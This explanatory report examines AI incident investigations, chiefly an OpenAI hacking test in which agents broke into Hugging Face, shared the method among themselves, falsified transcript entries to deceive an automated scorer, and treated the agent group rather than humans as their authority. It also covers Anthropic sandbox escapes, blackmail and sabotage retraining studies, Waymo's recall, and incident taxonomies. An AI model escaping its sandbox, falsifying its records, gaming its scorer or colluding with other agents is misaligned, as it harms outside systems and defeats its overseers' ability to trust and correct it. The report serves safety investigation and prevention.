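The shared service was a common cause of failure for all the sandboxes. It supplied software packages to the agents, and by design many of them used the same credential to reach it. It also allowed one agent's success to spread to the others. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent chance of one in a thousand of finding a way into some system. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. On average, only 1.2 agents get in if they cannot communicate, but about 840 (0.7 × 1,200)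 get in if a successful agent tells everyone how. Something like this happened on July 11, when one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours.

The test also lacked the standing instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding them reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of its previous level. This suggests the same models are much less dangerous in ordinary use. But developers will keep running tests without these safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do when someone removes them.

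### What the agents knew

Vague instructions contributed to several of Anthropic's incidents, but they explain less of the Hugging Face incident. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI omitted the exact wording from its report, so outsiders cannot check this description.

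The agents generally did not convince themselves that Hugging Face was part of the exercise, whereas Claude Mythos 5 did convince itself of this about its targets. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined for this question, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". This fits recklessness better than a false belief, although the sample was small.

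One agent declined to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a real researcher, which it considered a form of manipulation, but the same agent had found the login details that started the attack. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent did so. Some agents instead reported a problem to the other agents and treated the group as an authority that could approve or forbid an action.

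In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, dividing work among agents reduced the checks each one made. The group at OpenAI also persuaded individual agents to act against their own interests. Some agents agreed to risky experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information, and other agents pressed them to keep their promises. An investigator who read only one such agent's transcript would see it ruining its own task for no obvious reason.

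### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
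7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the messages. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not use resampling, the method that had changed Anthropic's diagnosis, on the model that ran 95 percent of the agents. Their conclusions about motives rest mostly on what the agents wrote and did.

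The investigators had to work out the order of events because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. But the check worked only where known times were close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

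A more serious problem was missing data. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and selected about 280 transcripts for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the messages, and the investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection. But many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimate that the collection captured a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the message service.

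The investigators did not discover until the third visit, when they had the extra data, that agents had falsified parts of their records. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the group's aims "shifted greatly" at that point. An inquiry that ended after two days would have missed some of the most important evidence.

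### AI analysts as a source of error

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, and wrote more than a thousand pages. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they expect that other errors remain.

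Bias was harder to detect. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a routine test. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved the change.

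GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so as an analyst it might have excused behaviour it would have engaged in itself. It could also have deliberately misled the investigators, who saw no sign of this but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced the risk of shared mistakes, though any AI analyst could still misread such long and cryptic records.

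These problems affect some findings more than others. A person can check a quotation or a message against the original record, but a claim such as "agents rarely tried to deceive humans" depends on the analysts recognising deception wherever it occurred, which was one of the things they were bad at.

### Falsified records

At least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false entries. These entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or a result that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". By contrast, the logs in the Gemini simulation described earlier were misleading but accurate.

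The agents did this because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag unless the transcript showed the intended attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags alone.

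Every falsification that the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. Several agents had tried to delete or change earlier entries, but the investigators found no case in which one had succeeded. Skilful falsifications would be designed to escape notice, so the investigators could have missed any that occurred. Wijk and colleagues reply that if agents had become that skilful, they would have expected to find some cases of intermediate skill. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but the search missed even a simple falsification by the agent that had started the main exchange of messages, so 7 percent is probably an underestimate.

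The agents made little effort to change their chains of thought, and many described the deception openly there. If they had also learned to hide their reasoning, investigators would have had a much less useful record.

### Where the two reports differ

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. The two accounts match on the main events but differ on three points.

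Accounts of the motive for the attack differ. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal the solutions, and early coverage such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but 89 were also looking for solutions or for records of other attempts at the tasks. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

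The sequence of events is better evidence. The agents could already generate the flags before they attacked Hugging Face, so they had little need to steal them. Agents that had not yet learned of this method, or did not trust it, may still have been looking for solutions. The motive matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet might deter an agent that wants to copy them, but not one that already has the right answer and fears disqualification.

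The reports also give different figures for the impossible tasks. OpenAI's 22 percent is the share that no model has ever answered correctly. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. If the lower estimate is right, about 269 tasks cannot be solved as intended, yet models have answered all but 198 correctly, so at least 71 of the correct answers would have come from an unintended method. This is possible if OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, but the developers' estimate may also be too high. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very difficult rather than impossible.

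The sharpest disagreement is about the falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its scorers and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and they believed a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI may have been referring to separate logs, or it may have missed the cases the investigators found, but neither report establishes which. Until someone compares the two sets of records, an investigator should not assume that any OpenAI log from these runs is complete and accurate.

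### Scope and redaction

Jackson and Ford mainly criticise OpenAI for choosing the investigators and deciding what they could see. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from the final week. But agents had begun exchanging messages in May, and broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well the company had responded.

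The outside inquiry examined the agents closely, but what the public knows about the control structure around them (training, monitoring and management) comes from OpenAI. The company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29. Neither was an independent review of OpenAI's decisions. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB could examine Uber's staffing and safety planning as well as the car, and it also criticised the state regulator.

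OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. It cut details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but readers cannot tell what those decisions changed.

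The investigators stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where their report notes it. They received free computing but no other payment. OpenAI invited them back twice when they asked for more data, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their account has some support, because the additional transcripts revealed the falsified entries, which reflected badly on OpenAI.

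They mostly agree with their critics on the larger issue. Cotra has said the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

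## How is a cause removed, and how can anyone tell that it is gone?

An investigation usually turns up several contributing factors, and someone then has to decide which of them to change. Take the hospital agent that got around a dose limit by splitting one prescription into two orders. The hospital and the agent's developer could respond in at least six ways:

| Repair | Example | What it can guarantee | What it may break |
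|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the code | The ordering program adds up a patient's orders before checking the limit | No total above the limit gets through this program | Legitimate repeat orders |
| Change the instructions | "Never split a rejected order" | Nothing, though splitting becomes less likely | Other behaviour, because a model responds to all its instructions together |
| Add a filter | A second model reviews each order and blocks suspicious ones | Nothing, though it catches some bad orders | Urgent orders that it blocks by mistake |
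| Restrict permissions | The agent drafts orders, and only a doctor can send them | The agent sends nothing by itself | The time saved, unless doctors approve drafts without reading them |
| Retrain the model | The developer rewards it for reporting rejected orders | Nothing, though every copy's tendencies change | Unrelated skills and habits |
| Withdraw the system | Doctors place all orders themselves | The agent does no more harm | Everything the agent did well |

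The patch, the restriction and the withdrawal can offer guarantees because they work regardless of what the model does. But the patched program cannot stop an agent that finds another way to order drugs, and a permission is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Withdrawal is often temporary, as when OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o while it worked out why an update had made the model sycophantic.

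### Anthropic's repairs to its tests

Anthropic combined several of these repairs after its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In its August 2026 account, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox is closed. The testers should first have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.

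The company also changed how it words instructions, so prompts should now use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the new wording still forbids using it, while the old wording becomes false and may lead a model to mistake a real website for part of a simulation.

The new filter is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. During training, a model that loses reward whenever the filter catches it may learn to avoid detection, so Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to remove that incentive.

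### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and other American states have similar laws. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi passing a stopped school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

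Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An update dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The older features malfunctioned because another part of the software had changed, much as in the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

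Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, and engineers identified the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The formal recall followed on December 10. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, the last on November 14.

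The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations in which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, and it asked Waymo to keep the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On November 24, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it had a software fix, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The restriction would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, but people could not have used the taxis then. Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

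The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB describes one of them in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

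This car seems to have started moving because a person gave a wrong answer, which is a different cause from the one in the recall. Waymo's fix could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. The recall report included only the citations that Waymo had linked to the original fault, so its count could not have revealed a second cause. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it has added an incident from March 25 to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

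In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the fix and determine what caused the later violations. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced them. The faulty update was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, and almost a year, or roughly 40 school weeks excluding holidays, passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents for the whole period and the weekly number had stayed the same, about 80 percent would have come after the fix (40 / 49). A share of 60 percent, though still a majority, would therefore suggest an improvement. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA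 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the actual share.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and reports it to the police. The first known violation, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

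Waymo did restrict its service over another fault, which could make a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The company limited freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to a 2026 recall notice from NHTSA. Such a restriction reduces the risk in the meantime but leaves the fault in the software. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days before Waymo announced recalls over these two faults, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

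### Retraining

Retraining changes the model's own tendencies, but it is hard to know how far the change extends. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which a Claude model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 percent of runs. The paper concluded that the main cause was that the model's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools.

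Training the model first on about 10,000 near-copies of the test, in which an AI resisted the temptation, reduced the rate only to 15 percent. The next set of examples was produced with extra instructions so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using more of them reduced it to about 1 percent.

The researchers also tried broader material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI in these conversations has no harmful action available to it, so they look quite different from the test. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best near-copies. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the advice barely helped:

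| Training material | Before improving the answers | After improving the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the test | 15% | 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice to users | 19% | About 1% |

On this test, the quality of the answers mattered more than how closely the training material resembled the test. Resemblance did matter on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on near-copies is therefore a risky repair, because the model can then pass the test while the problem persists elsewhere.

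Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence, though they mostly used older small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encourage it, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

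When training has taught a model to misbehave, the developer can go back to a copy saved before it learned to. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to collect a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. Going back is more certain than trying to train the habit away, but someone has to notice the problem early, and the model also loses whatever else it learned in those days.

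In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairing them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause such behaviour, but it does not show how much they contributed to any real incident, because they were much more concentrated than in ordinary training.

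### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the developer retrains the hospital agent and repeats the dosing task *n* times, and the agent never splits an order. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*^(−*pn*), so

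*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It shows how little a clean test can establish about a system that people use a million times a day:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

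Showing that a common failure has become less frequent takes far fewer runs than showing that it is gone. If a model misbehaves in 22 percent of runs, the probability of 13 clean runs in a row is 0.78¹³, or about 4 percent. Thirteen clean runs after a repair are therefore fairly good evidence of an improvement, although the rate could still be as high as 20 percent.

Only encounters with stopped school buses test Waymo's repair, so total mileage is a poor measure of how thoroughly it has been tested. NHTSA put the fleet's total at about two million miles a week in October 2025. The 12 citations came within 51 days, or about one per 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, 3.6 million miles without a citation would show that the rate had fallen if every mile tested the repair equally, and the fleet covers that distance in less than two weeks. Over a ten-week summer holiday, however, the cars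 could drive 20 million miles and provide almost no evidence about the repair. Waymo reports no citations since March, but that period includes a summer.

The rule also holds only if the tests match real use. Developers tend to build tests from the accident they have just investigated, and such tests may cover only one way the harm can happen. Waymo could have simulated thousands of stops in which the software correctly recognised the bus without ever including a remote worker's wrong answer. A model may also behave better because it recognises signs of a test, which could partly explain the newer Claude models' good results in the simulated hacking exercises.

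Developers can partly remedy this by keeping some tests out of the repair process, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their audit. Such a test gradually loses its value if developers keep using its results to choose between repairs, because they may pick one that just happens to do well on it. Monitoring after release covers the situations people encounter, but it finds a remaining fault only after the fault has caused another incident.

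### What a regression test adds

A single test can establish much more about corrected code. After fixing a fault, programmers usually write a regression test, which repeats the input that caused the failure and runs again after every later change. If the hospital corrects its original dose program to convert pounds to kilograms, the test can enter 44 pounds and check that the dose is 200 milligrams. The program gives the same answer every time, so passing once shows that the fault is gone for that input. A programmer can also read the corrected line and see that it works for other patient weights, but nobody can check a retrained model's parameters in this way.

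A regression test guards only against a failure that someone already knows about, and only if it reproduces the conditions that trigger it. On the Therac-25, a test that entered edits too slowly would have passed while the editing fault was still there. Testing at the right typing speed would have confirmed the repair but missed the counter that rolled over to zero in Yakima.

Testing parts separately can also miss faults in how they interact. The August update did not change Waymo's features for getting out of the way of buses, so those features would have passed any test that fed them the old predictions. A test could catch the fault only by running the new predictions and the old features together, with a school bus stopped in front of the car.

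## How are AI failures classified and counted?

Many of the failures a developer should test for happen at other organisations, so several groups collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which is meant to make similar incidents less likely, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Developers need a taxonomy, a set of defined categories, to find relevant cases among thousands. Governments also need counts to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

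Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause and others by harm. Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose between the two kinds, because people can use them to answer different questions.

### Classifying by cause

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, developed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. It records what a system was meant to do, what technology it used and which technical faults led to the harm. News reports nearly always reveal the goal but seldom the fault, so annotators work from one to the other:

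1. They take the system's goal, such as translation, from the reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see what technology those systems used.
3. They combine this with their own technical knowledge to choose the likely technology.
4. They look up how similar systems failed and choose the likely causes, such as unrepresentative training data.

Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and link it to passages in the reports. In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were only "potential". The share is probably higher for causes, because the total includes the goals. An average incident had 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technology and 3.78 for causes, or 7.41 altogether. If every goal was known, the "potential" share of the other labels was

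(0.513 × 7.41) / (2.43 + 3.78) ≈ 61 percent.

Annotators infer causes partly from earlier labels, so one wrong guess may lead to others and make a cause look more common than it is. Pittaras and McGregor do not report how often two annotators agreed.

Researchers at MIT devised a simpler causal taxonomy, which classifies harms by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after the system's release. These categories are easier to assign but give little detail. Replit's deleted database and Waymo's failure to stop for school buses both count as unintentional, caused by an AI system, and arising after release.

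Two taxonomies from 2025 deal specifically with agents. One is the *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The team based it on those tests and on interviews with practitioners. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that other AI systems share. Its main example is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction that an agent stores and later follows. Testers can use the list to decide what to look for. The team did not build it by labelling a set of accidents, so it does not show how common each failure is, and there is no annotator agreement to measure.

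The other is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. They studied about 150 transcripts of agents working in teams and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the specification, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty checks of the result. They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

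κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so two people who agree on 80 percent of cases when chance would give 50 percent have a kappa of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. MAST's annotators reached 0.88 after several rounds of discussing disagreements and revising the definitions. They had complete transcripts, which annotators of news reports lack. It also seems easier to agree on the kind of failure than on where it began, since LongRCA Bench's annotators often disagreed about the faulty step.

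### Classifying by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a framework that first classifies harm by whether it was tangible, meaning that there was an observable injury, loss or damage. It distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, then sorts harm into types such as physical injury, financial loss and human-rights violations. Paeth and colleagues report that 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database had CSET labels by 2024.

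MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as discrimination and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. It combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*), so its categories come mostly from what people feared rather than what had happened. The categories also mix harms with causes. "Malicious actors" identifies who caused the harm, and another domain covers the failures and limitations of AI systems, whatever harm they lead to.

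MIT also rates each incident's severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. Ten of the types come from CSET, and MIT added psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge, and child sexual exploitation. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that because incidents are rated one at a time, the scale misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

### One entry under three taxonomies

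Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database concerns an Australian patient who agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe added a false statement to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. An annotator might reasonably classify it like this:

| Taxonomy | Labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: transcribing appointments (known). Technology: speech recognition and a language model (potential). Cause: misheard speech or invented text (potential) | The patient's distress, and whether the doctor checked the record |
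| MIT causal taxonomy | An AI system, unintentionally, after release | How the error arose |
| CSET framework | Intangible harm that occurred; tangible harm that may yet occur if another doctor relies on the record | Why the scribe made the claim |

If the doctor had approved the record without reading it, another annotator could fairly classify the cause as human. To tell whether the scribe misheard speech or invented text, an investigator would need the recording and any transcript the scribe made before it wrote the summary. The labels don't show how many other patients' records contain similar errors.

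### Disagreement between annotators

Labelling thousands of incidents by hand is slow, so MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this approach on ten incidents, which two experts first classified independently. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act but only 0.31 on the severity of harm. MIT attributes the disagreement partly to incomplete reports.

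Several models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated severity ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was low, at 0.31. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the experts on every taxonomy. This result may not hold for other incidents, because the researchers had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents. They plan to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks.

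Allmendinger and colleagues obtained much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.92 between their main model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a human on 100 incidents. Their labels included the type of risk and the company involved, which are probably easier to judge than severity. They also compared Opus with a smaller Claude model and found agreement of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk. This comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy, because related models may make the same mistakes.

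Even when annotators agree, the number of categories can change a study's findings. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and checked whether each company had warned investors of that type of risk, before or after the incident. The companies had given no such warning for half of the incidents when risks were sorted into MIT's 24 subdomains, and for 42 percent when they were sorted into its seven broad domains. The share fell to 26 percent if a warning about any AI harm counted.

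### The main collections

| Collection and operator | What it includes | Sources | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (Responsible AI Collaborative) | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | News reports and public submissions, reviewed by editors | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository (an independent initiative of the same name) | Public events that caused or could have caused harm | Media reports and public submissions | 2,872 together with the AI Incident Database, without duplicates, in September 2026 |
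| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD) | Events that led to harm, and hazards as a separate class | News articles, sorted automatically | About 18,712 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026 |
| AI Incident Tracker (MIT) | Incidents in the AI Incident Database | The database's reports, classified by a language model | As for the AI Incident Database |
| Loss of Control Observatory (Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank) | Clear evidence of AI acting against people's intentions or concealing something | Screenshots and shared chats on the social network X | More than 1,600 in 2026 |
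| OpenAI's list | Misbehaviour by its own agents that OpenAI decides to publish | OpenAI's own investigations | 19 cases by October 16, 2026 |

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the source of the March figure for the AI Incident Database and also gives a total of 5,499 reports, or about four per incident. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 new incident numbers for May to July, and the numbering had reached 1697 by late September. Fortune reported the count of OpenAI's cases in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

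The OECD total is much larger than the others, mainly because the monitor uses software to group news articles into events and includes hazards in its count. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that the other two databases did not have, and 9,001 across all three.

Many entries in the AI Incident Database are not accidents. Of five incidents featured on its front page in September 2026, only the medical scribe's error was unintended. Two involved police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track women, one involved a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and one involved an attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. One of the police cases dates from 2022, so an entry can also be dated years after the event.

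The Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, looks for cases that rarely reach the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method in *Scheming in the wild*. They collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI along with signs of trouble or surprise. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420. A stronger model then scored each post, on a scale up to 9, for how convincingly it showed "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) or related behaviour. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026.

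The total depends heavily on the cutoff, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182. Two human reviewers who scored 52 posts had a kappa of 0.70, so they would sometimes disagree about whether a post met the cutoff. Only one incident scored 8, in which an agent publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer, and none scored 9.

### Why these counts are not accident rates

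Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose a database contains 20 harmful errors by dosing agents in one year and 40 in the next. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

| | Doses calculated | Harmful errors per million | Harmful errors | Share recorded | Entries |
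|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, if use grew | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, if use and press interest grew | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year, if the agents got worse | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

In two of the three versions of the second year, the number of entries doubles even though each dose is half as risky as before. The database contains only the last column. Companies rarely publish how much people use a system, and nobody knows how many harms go unrecorded.

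Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing figures for one real problem. They considered conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
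| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

Entries rose sixfold and total harm increased, even though the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half.

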